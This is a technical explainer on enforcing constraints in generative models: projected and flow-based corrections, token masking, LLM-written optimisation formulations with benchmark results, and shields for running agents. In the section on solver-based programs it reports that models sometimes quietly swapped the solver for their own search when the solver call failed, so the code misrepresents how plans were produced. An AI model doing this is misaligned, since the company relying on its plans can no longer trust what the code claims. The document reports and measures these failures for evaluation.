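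A closed convex set has exactly one point nearest to any proposed output, and standard algorithms can find it to within a small tolerance. Whole-number rules remove that advantage. Suppose the warehouses accept only lots of 10 and the model proposes (45, 35, 20), which totals 100. Rounding to the nearest lot, with halves rounded up, gives (50, 40, 20), which totals 110. Rounding down gives (40, 30, 20), which totals 90.

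The feasible plans (50, 30, 20) and (40, 40, 20) are tied as nearest to the proposal. Their average is the proposal, which isn't in whole lots, so the set of feasible plans isn't convex. Only six feasible plans exist in lots of 10, so a program could compare them all. For a large roster, finding the nearest whole-number plan is an optimisation problem that can be as hard as the original one.

### Projection at every step

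Christopher, Baek and Fioretto (2024), in *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models*, built projection into the sampling process of a diffusion model. At each noise level, their program repeats this update several times:

x ← P(x + γ s(x, t) + √(2γ) ε)

Here, s is the learned score, γ is the step size and ε is fresh Gaussian noise. The program moves the point towards more likely outputs, adds noise and projects the result onto the feasible set. Because the last operation is a projection, the output is feasible whatever the network has learned. Christopher and colleagues give this guarantee for convex sets.

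A single projection at the end would give the same guarantee, but the earlier projections are meant to keep the output realistic. Christopher and colleagues prove, under further assumptions, that a step from a projected point lands on average no farther from the feasible set than a step from an unprojected point, so the last correction should be small. In one test, they generated images of a material's microstructure with a required porosity. A single final projection visibly damaged the images, while repeated projection matched the image quality of a model that received the porosity as an input but often failed to produce it.

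Another experiment used a nonconvex problem, in which a path had to avoid obstacles absent from the training data. Projected diffusion found a collision-free path on the first attempt in 100% of cases on each of two maps, compared with 77.1% and 53.3% for a standard diffusion planner. Passing the standard planner's paths to an optimiser afterwards didn't improve either figure. The result is encouraging, but it isn't backed by a proof, and two maps are a small test.

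Projection can also fail when the feasible set is nonconvex, because an algorithm that searches for the nearest feasible point may never reach it. A guarantee based on projection is useful only if a program can compute the projection.

### Constraints on unfinished plans

The constraints describe finished plans, but projected diffusion also applies them to noisy, unfinished ones. Suppose a flow model moves in a straight line from (0, 0, 0) to the cheapest plan, (50, 40, 10). Halfway there, it is at (25, 20, 5), which totals only 50. The path needs no correction, but a projection at this point would add 16.7 to each quantity, giving (41.7, 36.7, 21.7). Repeated corrections like this can pull a model away from the plans it learned.

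Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe (2026), in *Predict-Project-Renoise*, address this problem with three operations at each noise level:

1. **Predict.** The program takes an ordinary denoising step.
2. **Project.** It adjusts the noisy point until the network's prediction of the finished output satisfies the constraint.
3. **Renoise.** It takes that prediction, adds back the amount of noise that belongs to this stage, and repeats the projection and renoising a set number of times.

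In an ideal version, the program would draw a feasible finished output at random, with the correct probabilities, then add the noise back. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe prove that repeating these two steps leads to the correct constrained distribution at each noise level, whatever the starting point. The practical algorithm replaces the random draw with a single estimate, which introduces a bias that further repetition can't remove.

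In 24 two-dimensional test settings, 79.0% of the samples met the constraint within a tight tolerance, compared with 31.6% for the next best method and 1.4% for projected diffusion. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a model of chaotic waves, the rate was 82.7%, and no other method exceeded 1%. Projected diffusion scored 100% in path planning, but these tests differed in using nonlinear equalities and giving every method the same computing budget. Its low scores here show that the guarantee for convex sets is a poor guide to performance on other problems.

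Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe's method doesn't guarantee that any single sample is feasible. With 79% of samples feasible, a company could add rejection sampling and would need about 1.3 draws on average to get a feasible one. The method also requires a differentiable constraint, so it can't handle whole-number rules unless someone extends it.

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Chance-Constrained Flow Matching for High-Fidelity Constraint-Aware Generation*, loosen the constraints early in sampling and tighten them later. On a straight path from x₀ to x₁, the finished output can be calculated from any intermediate point:

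x₁ = (xₜ − (1 − t)x₀) / t

Once the program has corrected a point, the original x₀ no longer fits the path. Liang and colleagues therefore treat x₀ as random and require the calculated x₁ to be feasible with probability α = tⁿ/2, where n controls how quickly the constraint tightens. For warehouse 1, with n = 1 and starting noise with a standard deviation of 20 units, the condition becomes

xₜ/t ≤ 50 − 20 × ((1 − t)/t) × Φ⁻¹(α)

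where Φ⁻¹(α) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability α. The limit on xₜ/t is about 63.5 halfway through, 50.3 at t = 0.9 and exactly 50 at the end. The output is feasible if the program computes the last projection exactly.

They also derive a bound that explains why early corrections do more damage. If eₖ is the size of the correction at step k of N, the distance between the corrected output and the one the model would have produced without corrections is at most

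Σ γᴺ⁻¹⁻ᵏ eₖ, summed over k = 0, …, N − 1

where γ is above 1 if the velocity field varies from place to place. With γ = 1.1 and 20 steps, a correction at the first step counts about six times as much as an equal one at the last. In a small test with a known correct distribution, one projection at the end came closer to that distribution than repeated projection, and the gradual method came closer than both. Repeated projection therefore doesn't always preserve quality better than a single final correction, as it did in the microstructure test.

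Liang and colleagues also tested their method on molecular docking, which predicts how a small molecule fits into a protein. With one sample and ten steps, 78.8% of its results were physically valid, compared with 56.2% for repeated projection. Even with ten samples to choose from, only 85.0% were valid. One reason some results were still invalid is that, to save time, the method projected onto an approximation of the real constraints, and its guarantee applies only to that approximation.

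Li, Alim and Azizan (2025), in *HardFlow*, leave the intermediate points unconstrained. At each step, their program predicts the finished output x̄ and solves

minimise w C(x) + ½‖x − x̄‖², subject to x being feasible

where C is an optional cost and w is its weight. It then moves to the intermediate point that fits the solution. At the last step the solution is the output, so it satisfies the constraints whenever a feasible plan exists. The proof takes for granted that the optimiser solves this last problem, which is a strong assumption if the feasible set isn't convex.

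With the cost term, the optimiser can make a plan cheaper as well as feasible. If the prediction is (53, 32, 18) and w is 0, the solution is the projection, (50, 32, 18). As w rises, units move from warehouse 3 to warehouse 2. When w is 16 or more, the solution is the cheapest plan, (50, 40, 10), and the optimiser has replaced most of what the model contributed.

### Correction without repeated projection

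Some methods reduce the violation gradually, which can be much faster than solving a projection problem at every step. *Efficient Diffusion Models under Nonconvex Equality and Inequality Constraints via Landing* (Jeon, Muehlebach and Tao, 2026) adds a pull towards the feasible set that makes the violation decay exponentially. If the total in the allocation example starts at 103 and each step halves the excess, about 0.003 units remain after ten steps. For a capacity limit, the method pulls towards a point slightly inside the limit, so in continuous time the violation reaches zero after a finite time.

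The theory covers nonconvex sets if the constraints are smooth and their gradients behave regularly near the feasible set. But a computer has to take finite steps, which leave small violations. In a test on the molecule alanine dipeptide, the average violation of the equality constraints was about 7 × 10⁻⁵. A single projection at the end reduced it to 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. A variant that projected at every step failed on 20% of its trajectories and spent 91% of its time on projections. The landing method had no failures and was almost nine times as fast, but it needed momentum. Jeon and colleagues report that a simpler version was unstable on such mixed constraints.

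Kurtz and Davydov (2026), in *Constrained Flow Matching via Lagrangian Dual Flows*, make the correction stronger for as long as a violation persists. For an equality g(x) = 0, they extend the flow equation to

dx/dt = v(x, t) − Jᵀλ − c Jᵀg(x)
dλ/dt = g(x) / (1 − t)²

where J contains the derivatives of g, c is a fixed penalty and λ accumulates past violations. If the total is 103, then g = 3, and λ grows at a rate of 12 at t = 0.5 and 300 at t = 0.9. The correction therefore acts mostly near the end, when the plan has taken shape.

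They prove that the violation shrinks at least as fast as a constant times (1 − t)ᵃ, for some positive a, and so vanishes as t approaches 1. The proof assumes that the functions are smooth, that the path stays bounded, and that the constraints' gradients remain independent and don't change too much along the path. Linear constraints always meet the last condition because their gradients are constant. But gradients can't be independent when there are more constraints than variables, which is a problem for many operational tasks. Kurtz and Davydov make similar assumptions for inequalities, so their theorem probably doesn't cover the allocation example, which has six inequalities and only three variables.

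The experiments with inequalities also use a simplified version of the equations that doesn't yet have a full convergence proof. On paths around six obstacles, the average violation was 2 × 10⁻⁴ without a final correction and 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ with one. Each path took about 49 milliseconds, compared with 3.9 seconds for a method that solved an optimisation problem at every step. The theorem guarantees feasibility but not the right distribution, so the model may return feasible plans in proportions that differ from those in the training data.

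| Method | Guarantee | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Projected diffusion | Feasible output | Convex feasible set |
| Predict-Project-Renoise | None for a single sample | Differentiable constraints |
| Chance-constrained flow matching | Feasible output | Exact final projection |
| HardFlow | Feasible output | Optimiser solves the final problem |
| Landing | Violation decays exponentially in continuous time | Smooth constraints with regular gradients |
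| Lagrangian dual flows | Violation tends to zero as t approaches 1 | Independent gradients that vary little |

A company can allow for small remaining violations of a capacity limit by giving the program a slightly lower limit. If the error never exceeds 0.001 of a unit, a limit of 49.999 keeps the result within the real limit of 50. This doesn't help when a quantity must be a whole number or a load must go entirely to one of two depots.

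Developers can also include constraints in training through primal-dual methods, which raise the penalty on a constraint while the model violates it and lower the penalty otherwise. These methods typically enforce a constraint on average:

E[g(x)] ≤ 0

A model that sends warehouse 1 either 45 or 55 units, with equal probability, meets the warehouse's capacity of 50 on average but overfills it half the time. The developer can instead limit the rate of violations to, say, 1%, but one plan in 100 may still be infeasible. A company that needs every plan to be feasible would have to check or correct each one.

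### Outputs that can't leave the feasible set

Sometimes a developer can choose a formula that turns any numbers from the network into a feasible plan. The three warehouses can hold 120 units, so a plan for 100 units leaves exactly 20 spaces empty. Let the network produce any three numbers z, and let the softmax function turn them into positive shares that add up to 1. Then

x = (50, 40, 30) − 20 × softmax(z)

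is always feasible if units are divisible. The quantities add up to 120 − 20 = 100, no capacity is exceeded, and no quantity falls below 10. The network can't produce an infeasible plan, even before training.

For whole units, the model can assign the 20 empty spaces one at a time, choosing a warehouse for each. Every sequence of choices gives a feasible plan. Because the model now generates the empty spaces, the plan cannot exceed a warehouse's capacity or miss the total.

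These formulas have limits. Softmax shares are always positive in exact arithmetic, so the continuous version can approach the cheapest plan, (50, 40, 10), but never reach it. The formula also depends on the numbers in the problem. For an order of 70 units, 50 spaces must stay empty, and the formula could assign more than 30 of them to warehouse 3, giving that warehouse a negative quantity.

A more general formula takes a weighted average of the corners of the feasible set. The allocation example has three corners: (30, 40, 30), (50, 20, 30) and (50, 40, 10). Any weighted average of them is feasible if units are divisible. But 300 variables that can each lie anywhere between 0 and 1 give 2³⁰⁰ corners, far too many to list.

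A differentiable projection layer does not need a special formula. The developer makes projection the last operation of the network and includes it in training, so the network learns from the corrected plan instead of the raw proposal. This requires the projection's derivatives, which give the training method the effect of each proposed quantity on the projected plan. For example, at (53, 32, 18), raising the second quantity by one unit changes the projected plan to (50, 32.5, 17.5).

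Raising the first quantity to 54 doesn't change the projected plan, because the projection still cuts it to 50. If the training loss depends only on the projected plan, the network gets no signal that the first quantity was too high. The layer also has to solve a projection problem for every training example, and its guarantee has the same limits as that of any other projection.

### Masking tokens in a language model

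Language models choose from a fixed list of tokens, so a program can remove the invalid ones before each draw. In constrained decoding, also known as masking, the program sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the others:

P′(i) = P(i) / Σⱼ P(j), summed over the allowed tokens j

The program has to look ahead to know which tokens to allow. In the allocation example, warehouses 2 and 3 can together hold only 70 units, so the first quantity must be between 30 and 50. If the model writes 50, the second quantity can be anything from 20 to 40. If it writes 30, the second must be exactly 40. The remaining units go to warehouse 3. With this mask, even an untrained model would write a feasible plan.

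The same rule applies within a number. If each digit is a separate token, the model may start with "5", but the next digit must be "0". The text so far must always have at least one valid completion.

If the mask checked only the capacities, the model could write 35 after 30, which would leave no valid token for the last warehouse. Zhao and colleagues' rectangle filter had the same weakness.

For many file formats, programs can do the necessary look-ahead quickly. A grammar is a set of rules for building valid strings, such as the rules of JSON, a common format for exchanging data. For the grammars developers normally use, a parser can check whether a partial text can be extended into a valid one. If the mask applies this check correctly, every completed output follows the format, though a length limit can still cut the output off before it is complete.

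A valid JSON answer can still contain an infeasible plan. A developer could write a grammar for the allocation example that lists all 231 feasible plans, but this quickly becomes impractical for larger problems. Simple grammars can't do arithmetic, so they need a separate state for every combination of remaining capacities. For ten machines, each with 0 to 50 free units, there are 51¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, combinations.

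Rules about order cause the same difficulty. To restrict which tasks can come next, a grammar has to record which tasks are already in the schedule, and 30 tasks can form about a billion different sets. A purpose-built program can avoid listing these sets by tracking the scheduled tasks as the model writes. It allows a task once every task that must precede it is in the schedule. If no tasks depend on each other in a circle, at least one task is always available until the schedule is complete.

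Adding a deadline and a limited number of workers makes the look-ahead much harder. To decide whether a partial schedule can still finish on time, the program may have to solve a scheduling problem at every choice. A cautious test would block some feasible schedules, while a lenient one would sometimes leave the model with no valid token. The program could then go back and try another branch, but it would be doing much of the work of a solver.

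### What masking does to the probabilities

Even a perfect mask can change the relative probabilities of feasible plans. Suppose the model starts 90% of its plans with 40 and the other 10% with 50, and that 1% of its continuations are feasible after 40 and 90% after 50. Without the mask, about 91% of the feasible plans it generates start with 50. With the mask, 90% start with 40, because both starts have feasible completions and the mask therefore allows both.

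Rejection sampling gives almost the opposite result. Feasible plans that start with 40 have a total probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and those that start with 50 have 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so about 91% of accepted plans start with 50. The mask forces the model to finish plans starting with 40, which it would otherwise nearly always have made infeasible. The resulting plans are feasible but may be poor.

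A program can correct for this by generating several masked plans and weighting them. To get a plan's weight, it takes the total probability of the allowed tokens before rescaling at each step and multiplies these totals together. If all the violations in the example come at the second number, plans that start with 40 get a weight of 0.01 and plans that start with 50 get 0.9, which restores the proportions from rejection sampling. This requires more draws than masking alone, and if most of the plans have tiny weights, it may require nearly as many as rejection sampling.

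### Whether masking makes answers worse

Researchers still disagreed in 2026 about whether masking harms the quality of answers. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that format restrictions reduced models' performance on reasoning tasks, and that stricter restrictions generally reduced it more. But Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) found in *JSONSchemaBench* that constrained decoding improved results by up to 4%.

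These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Tam and colleagues tested instructions to use a format as well as enforced formats, so their results don't isolate the effect of masking. In one task, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON output put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't improve the answer. A developer can avoid this harm, which comes from the order of the fields, by putting the reasoning first or leaving it unmasked.

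The distortion of probabilities is harder to avoid. It should be small when the model would nearly always follow the rule anyway, as current models usually do with JSON. It could be large for capacities and deadlines, where the mask may often have to block what the model would otherwise generate. Both studies used tasks such as school mathematics, with rules about format, so their results are weak evidence about masks that enforce operational constraints.

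A company can measure the effect on its own problems by running the same model with a mask and with rejection sampling, then comparing the cost of the feasible plans. It should compare only problems that both methods solved. Otherwise, masking could look worse because it also returned plans for the hard problems on which rejection sampling ran out of time.

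## Can the model leave the decision to a solver?

A language model can describe the problem and let a solver choose the plan. The model translates a planner's request into variables, an objective and constraints, usually as program code. If the solver works correctly, its plan satisfies every constraint in the formulation. But the formulation may differ from the real problem, and in tests on hard problems it often did.

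### The right answer to the wrong problem

Suppose the model translates the allocation example but omits the capacity of warehouse 1. The solver then sends everything to that warehouse because it is the cheapest. It returns (100, 0, 0) at a cost of 100, and correctly reports that no plan costs less under the constraints it received. The plan is infeasible because warehouse 1 has room for only 50 units, but it appears better than the true optimum, which costs 160.

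Let F be the real feasible set and F′ the feasible set the formulation defines. F′ is too large if it contains plans that aren't in F, usually because a constraint is missing or too loose. It is too small if it leaves out plans in F, because a constraint is too strict or doesn't belong there. A formulation can have both faults.

| Error in the formulation | Feasible set | Solver's answer | Consequence |
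|---|---|---|---|
| No capacity for warehouse 1 | Too large | (100, 0, 0), cost 100 | 50 units don't fit |
| No capacity for warehouse 3 | Too large | (50, 40, 10), cost 160 | None for this order |
| Capacity of warehouse 1 entered as 40 | Too small | (40, 40, 20), cost 180 | The plan works but costs 20 too much |
| Capacity of warehouse 1 entered as 5 | Too small | No feasible plan | The company turns away an order it could fill |

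An independent checker would reject (100, 0, 0). It would accept (40, 40, 20), because that plan is feasible in reality, and the company might never notice the extra cost. An old plan can reveal the error. If the company once filled the same order with (50, 40, 10), then 180 can't be the lowest cost.

The missing capacity limit for warehouse 3 does no harm until a large order arrives. No plan can place 125 units, but the solver would return (50, 40, 35) instead of reporting that the problem is infeasible. A checker would reject that plan too.

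The checker helps only if it contains the constraint that the formulation lacks. If the company builds its checker from the model's formulation, the checker will also accept (100, 0, 0). Retries don't help, because the solver will keep choosing a plan that costs 100 until someone corrects the formulation.

### Wrong answers from solver-based programs

In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 problems, including scheduling, packing and routing. For each problem, a model wrote a program that ran on many sets of data, 4,577 in total. The program either contained the model's own search algorithm in Python or passed the constraints to the OR-Tools solver. In the solver versions, the model wrote the constraints in Python or in MiniZinc, a language made for this purpose. Each run had a limit of 256 seconds, and a verifier checked whether the answer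 was feasible and, if the problem had an objective, optimal.

The first figure in each table cell is the share of all runs that gave a correct answer. The figure in brackets is the share of returned answers that were correct.

| What the model writes | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own search algorithm | 63.4% (81.2%) | 60.6% (85.6%) | 29.1% (60.9%) |
| Constraints in Python, for the solver | 70.2% (89.3%) | 71.6% (87.8%) | 43.9% (83.9%) |
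| Constraints in MiniZinc, for the solver | 52.2% (92.4%) | 54.4% (92.5%) | 30.0% (88.8%) |

With a solver, between 7.5% and 16% of the returned answers were wrong, compared with 14% to 39% without one. MiniZinc produced the fewest answers but the most reliable ones, partly because its compiler rejects some faulty formulations before the solver starts. Most of the missing answers came from runs that hit the time limit.

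Nearly all the wrong answers from the solver versions broke a constraint of the real problem, so a checker could have caught them. Wang and colleagues examined the twelve problems with the most such failures in the Python solver version. These problems accounted for 750 of the 837 failures, and every one of the 750 came from a mistranslation. In 38% of them, the model dropped one or two constraints from a long description. In 16%, it used the standard formulation of a famous problem, although the description differed. In 10%, it misread a special marker in the data, such as a zero. The other 36% involved an ambiguous output format, so some of those plans may have been sound but written in a form the verifier parsed differently.

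When asked for a faster program, the weakest model, DeepSeek-V3.2, saw its share of correct runs with the Python solver version fall from 43.9% to 36.5%, partly because it added limits it had guessed but not proved. In the allocation example, wrongly limiting warehouse 3 to 5 units would leave room for only 95, and the solver would report that no plan exists. The two stronger models changed little, and the typical gain in speed was at most 12%.

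Models can also bypass the solver. Unless the instructions forbade it, they sometimes wrote programs that used a custom search for difficult cases when the solver call failed. A company that sees OR-Tools in the code could wrongly assume that a solver had produced every plan.

### Larger problems and newer models

*FrontierOR* (2026) has 180 tasks from operations research papers, and a typical large problem has about 40,000 variables and 18,000 constraints. Twelve models wrote programs from plain-language descriptions, with Gurobi available as a solver. Each program had one hour on a single processor core, and a checker hidden from the models tested its plans. The table shows five of the models.

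| Model (2026 release) | Programs that ran on a small test | Large problems with a feasible plan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | 99% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 99% | 58% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February) | 98% | 47% |
| Qwen3.8-Max (August) | 99% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 93% | 34% |

The difference between the columns overstates the number of faulty formulations. It includes programs that ran out of time, and many programs used their own search methods instead of leaving the whole search to Gurobi.

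Errors in stating constraints, such as omitting a capacity limit, made up 39.1% of the errors in Claude Opus 4.6's programs and 34.8% to 45.7% of those in three weaker models' programs. For Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary programming errors were the largest category, at 32.0% and 34.6%. These are shares of each model's errors, so they don't show how many of its programs had a wrong constraint.

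Feedback from the checker helped a great deal. On the 50 hardest tasks, the researchers let GPT-5.6 Sol revise existing programs in up to 20 trials per task, using feedback that included the constraints each plan had violated. On data not used in the revisions, the share of feasible plans rose from 65% to between 89% and 96% with the three revision methods. Some of the researchers had helped develop the method that reached 96%. All three methods relied on checkers that experts had verified, and a company would have to supply its own.

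### The 91% and 0.5% figures

The largest reported gap between solvable and correct formulations comes from *ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which introduced 190 retail problems in which shelf lives, storage limits and delivery times interact, typically with 10 to 30 constraints. With one model, the solver found a solution for 91.1% of the formulations, but only about one of the 190 formulations (0.5%) was correct. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) identifies the model as DeepSeek-V3.2 and gives the corresponding figures for Claude Opus as 72.1% and 22.6%.

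The 91.1% means that the solver could satisfy the constraints the model had written, which may not be the real ones. The 0.5% doesn't show how many plans a retailer could have carried out, because a formulation that omits a cost counts as wrong even if its plan is feasible. The 190 problems are 38 types with five sets of numbers each, so misunderstanding one type can produce five wrong results.

Lian and colleagues call a program a silent failure if it runs and returns a solution to a wrong formulation. For the strongest model, their system, ReLoop, raised the share of correct formulations from 22.6% to 31.1% and the share of programs that ran from 72.1% to 100%. The share that ran but were wrong therefore rose from about 50% to 69%. A company that treated a successful run as a sign of correctness would have accepted more wrong programs with ReLoop than without it.

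Models score much higher on simpler problems. Peran and colleagues list a best score of 97.3% on NL4Opt, a collection of short linear problems, and 57% on a collection of industrial problems. They call such scores optimistic because 15–54% of the answers in benchmark keys are wrong. But wrong answers in a key don't necessarily inflate scores, since they can also cause correct formulations to be marked wrong.

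### Changing a number and solving again

If a capacity limit is in the formulation, shrinking it drastically should usually change the answer. ReLoop multiplies a capacity by 0.001, solves the problem again and computes

r = |z′ − z| / |z|

where z is the original best value and z′ the new one. If r is below 5%, ReLoop treats the constraint as probably missing and asks the model for a repair. If r is above 30%, or the problem becomes infeasible, it treats the constraint as present. It takes no action in between.

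In the allocation example, warehouses 2 and 3 can hold only 70 units together, so cutting warehouse 1's capacity to 0.05 units makes a correct formulation infeasible. If the formulation omits the limit, the cost stays at 100 and r is 0. The test also works for warehouse 3, because the other two warehouses can hold only 90 units. It can therefore detect a missing limit even when that limit doesn't affect today's plan.

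But a constraint can be wrong even if changing its number changes the result. If the model had allowed warehouse 1 twice its capacity, the problem would still become infeasible and the test would miss the error. The test can also flag a correct constraint. If there were a fourth warehouse that cost 10 per unit, the cheapest plan wouldn't use it, so shrinking its capacity would change nothing even if the limit were in place.

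ReLoop also undoes any repair that changes the best value by more than 4%, to stop the model from damaging a formulation that was nearly right. Restoring the capacity of warehouse 1 is the correct repair, but ReLoop would discard it because it raises the cost from 100 to 160, a change of 60%.

*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) points out another weakness, which is that the test requires identifying which number in the program is the capacity. ReLoop uses a language model for this, and that model may overlook the same constraint again. The paper instead has a model first list every number with its role, and write the formulation in a separate step, so that the two steps can fail independently. A misleading problem description could still cause the same mistake in both.

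A simpler test checks for data that the program never uses. *OptiLoop* (2026) includes such a test for costs. The same test for capacities would catch a program that never reads the capacity of warehouse 1, but not one that applies that capacity to the wrong warehouse.

### Comparing two formulations

Language models often write a problem twice, in mathematical notation and in code, and a program can test whether the two versions agree. *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold. The solver searches for a plan that one version allows and the other forbids. If the code omits warehouse 1's capacity limit, for example, the solver could return (60, 40, 0). If the solver proves that no such plan exists, the two feasible sets are identical.

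They applied this test to 3,034 problems, using formulations from six sizes of Qwen2.5, an older family of models. The mathematics and the code disagreed in 1,905 of the 9,772 pairs with a definite result (about 19%). Among 951 pairs that they analysed in full, the code had a constraint missing from the mathematics in 546 cases, and the mathematics had one missing from the code in 415.

Agreement between the mathematics and the code doesn't prove that either is right, since both can omit the same requirement. After repairs, the two matched in 88.2% of all outputs, but only 40.2% both matched and had the right answer. Nearly half of the outputs therefore matched but had the wrong answer, at least according to the benchmarks' answer keys. Zhang and colleagues can also test a formulation against requirements taken from the original text, but a person or a program has to translate those requirements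 first.

The method is exact for linear constraints with whole or fractional quantities, and fast on small problems. With a ten-second limit, it reached a result for 94.6% of the problems, but only four of the 14 with at least 1,000 constraints.

*ORGEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's formulation with a correct reference. It represents each formulation as a graph, with one node for every variable and every constraint. A line joins each constraint to every variable it contains and is labelled with that variable's coefficient. It then colours the nodes according to their properties and their neighbours' colours, and compares the results. The order and names of the variables make no difference. In the allocation example, a formulation that omits the capacity of warehouse 1 is missing one constraint node.

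The comparison doesn't need to solve the problem, and it took about 32 seconds on average for 25 problems that no solver had yet solved. But it rejects some formulations that are equivalent to the reference. For example, a model could replace x₁ ≤ 50 with x₁ + s₁ = 50, where s₁ ≥ 0 is the unused space. Both allow the same plans, but their graphs differ, so ORGEval counts the model's version as wrong. The best models in the study, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4, scored 54.8%, so their real accuracy may have been higher.

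A company that asks a model for a new formulation has no reference formulation to compare it with, so it can't use graph comparison to approve the new one. It can still use graph comparison to choose between models by testing them on old problems.

### Audits by language models

An audit can look for errors without a reference or a second version. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses several language-model agents to compare the description, the mathematics and the code. Separate agents look for errors in the objective, variables, constraints and code, and a final step merges their findings.

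Experts labelled 6,292 formulations written by thirteen models for this study. Depending on the model, up to 31.1% of the formulations with the right optimal value still had an error, like the missing capacity of warehouse 3. Benchmarks that compare only optimal values count such formulations as correct.

OptArgus had an F1 score of 0.617 on these formulations, compared with 0.521 for a single agent that did everything at once. The F1 score combines the share of faulty formulations that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are justified. A detector with 62% on both would score about the same as OptArgus. OptArgus also raised false alarms on 14.7% of a separate set of 484 correct formulations. It is useful for deciding which formulations an expert should read first, but too unreliable for approving one.

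Zhang and colleagues tested two other detectors on their pairs of mathematics and code. Opt-Verifier, which relies on a language model's judgement, flagged 86.9% of the mismatched pairs but also 58.2% of the matching ones, so only about 27% of the pairs it flagged were mismatched. ReLoop flagged 9.5% of the mismatched pairs and 0.4% of the matching ones. The comparison puts ReLoop at some disadvantage because it is designed to detect constraints that are in the description but not in the code. Still, passing its test is weak evidence that a formulation is right.

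### Repairing an infeasible formulation

When a formulation is infeasible, a model can look for the mistake in the solver's minimal set of conflicting constraints. The set narrows the search, which helps when there are thousands of constraints, but it doesn't show which number is wrong. If the capacity of warehouse 1 is entered as 5 instead of 50, the set contains the same four constraints as in the 130-unit example.

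Here too, a model could remove the conflict by deleting a real limit. If it deletes the capacity limit on warehouse 2, the solver returns (5, 95, 0) and reports success. Before the repair, the error at least stopped the process.

*OptiRepair* (Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2026) therefore adds a second stage. After the model removes the conflict, five checks based on inventory theory test whether the repaired formulation makes operational sense. *ORLoopBench* (2026) tests models on the same cycle of inspecting conflicts and making repairs.

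This method can't find a missing constraint, because leaving one out never creates a conflict. It can also do harm when the real problem has no feasible plan, because the correct answer is then "no plan exists" and any repair that produces a plan is a mistake. ReLoop treats infeasibility as a failure and requests a new formulation, even though its benchmark includes problems that are deliberately tight or infeasible.

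### Deployed systems and reusable formulations

Peran and colleagues cite two commercial deployments. OptiGuide answers supply-chain questions at Microsoft with a reported accuracy of 93%, and Nvidia's cuOpt made routing 120 times faster. Neither figure measures how often a formulation omitted a constraint. At 93% accuracy, seven answers in 100 are wrong, which may be acceptable for an analyst's questions but not for plans that take effect without review.

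A company that solves the same kind of problem every day doesn't need a new translation each time. An expert can review the formulation once, and a program can then insert each day's orders and capacities from a database. An error in the formulation would recur every day, but the company would have many chances to notice it in the plans.

Keeping the data out of the translation also avoids a weakness that *OR-LLM-Bench* reports. Leading models could usually work out the structure of a problem, but had trouble attaching large tables of numbers to the right variables. Once a problem description passed a certain length, they abruptly stopped matching variables to the right constraints. For GPT-5 nano, that limit was only about 2,000 tokens on one task.

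New questions are harder to handle. If a planner asks what happens when warehouse 2 closes on Friday, the model can set its capacity to 0 in the reviewed formulation, and the planner can check that one change. If the planner asks the model to keep food and flammable goods in separate warehouses, the model has to write new variables and constraints, which someone has to review before the company relies on the solver's answer.

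## How are actions kept within limits while the system runs?

A running system stays within its limits if every action leaves at least one allowed action for the next step. Engineers enforce this with a program that blocks or changes unsafe actions before they take effect. They also prepare a fallback, a simpler way of operating that takes over when something goes wrong. Both depend on a correct description of how the operation behaves.

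### Why checking each action alone isn't enough

Suppose a company has a full 20-megawatt-hour (MWh) battery that can recharge by 5 MWh an hour. The company must deliver 20 MWh to the grid in hour 4. An agent decides every hour how much energy to sell.

In hour 1 the price is high and the agent sells all 20 MWh stored in the battery. This breaks no limit, because the battery holds that much. But it can recharge by only 5 MWh in each of hours 2 and 3, so it will hold only 10 MWh in hour 4, when 20 are due. No action after hour 1 can prevent this failure, even though no limit is broken until hour 4.

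A check of a complete four-hour plan would catch the mistake, but only if the agent writes such a plan and keeps to it. An agent that decides hour by hour needs a rule about how much charge it leaves behind. We can find the rule by working backwards, with Eₖ for the charge after hour k:

E₃ ≥ 20
E₂ + 5 ≥ 20, so E₂ ≥ 15
E₁ + 5 ≥ 15, so E₁ ≥ 10

The agent can therefore sell at most 10 MWh in hour 1. Its options in hour 2 depend on the remaining charge. With 18 MWh left it can sell up to 3 MWh, with 12 it must recharge at least 3, and with 10 it must recharge at the full rate.

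If n is the number of whole hours left for recharging, the rule is E ≥ 20 − 5n. Any charge that satisfies the rule allows an action after which the rule still holds, a property called recursive feasibility. A state consists of the hour and the charge, and control engineers call the set of states that satisfy the rule an invariant set. If the next delivery is a day later, the empty battery has plenty of time to recharge after hour 4, so the company can follow the rule indefinitely.

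Keeping the battery full until hour 4 would also be safe, but then the agent could never sell anything. Engineers therefore look for the largest invariant set they can compute.

The rule also assumes that the charger always adds 5 MWh an hour. If the rate can vary, the company has to use the lowest rate it can guarantee:

| Guaranteed recharge per hour | Charge needed after hour 1 | Most the agent can sell in hour 1 |
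|---|---|---|
| 5 MWh | 10 MWh | 10 MWh |
| 4 MWh | 12 MWh | 8 MWh |
| 2 MWh | 16 MWh | 4 MWh |
| 0 MWh | 20 MWh | 0 MWh |

If the charger might fail completely, no sale is safe. If the charge gauge can be wrong by 0.5 MWh, the company has to add 0.5 MWh to the first three minimums, and it can't be sure of meeting the delivery with a battery that holds exactly 20 MWh. A guarantee always needs a bound on what can go wrong, such as the 0.5 MWh limit on the gauge's error.

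### Shields, barrier functions and predictive filters

A **shield** is a program that blocks or replaces any action that could take the system out of an invariant set. Engineers compute this set beforehand from a formal model, which lists the possible states, the actions and every state that could follow each action. They start with all the states that break no limit and delete each state from which no action is certain to lead to a remaining state. They repeat this until no more states need to be deleted.

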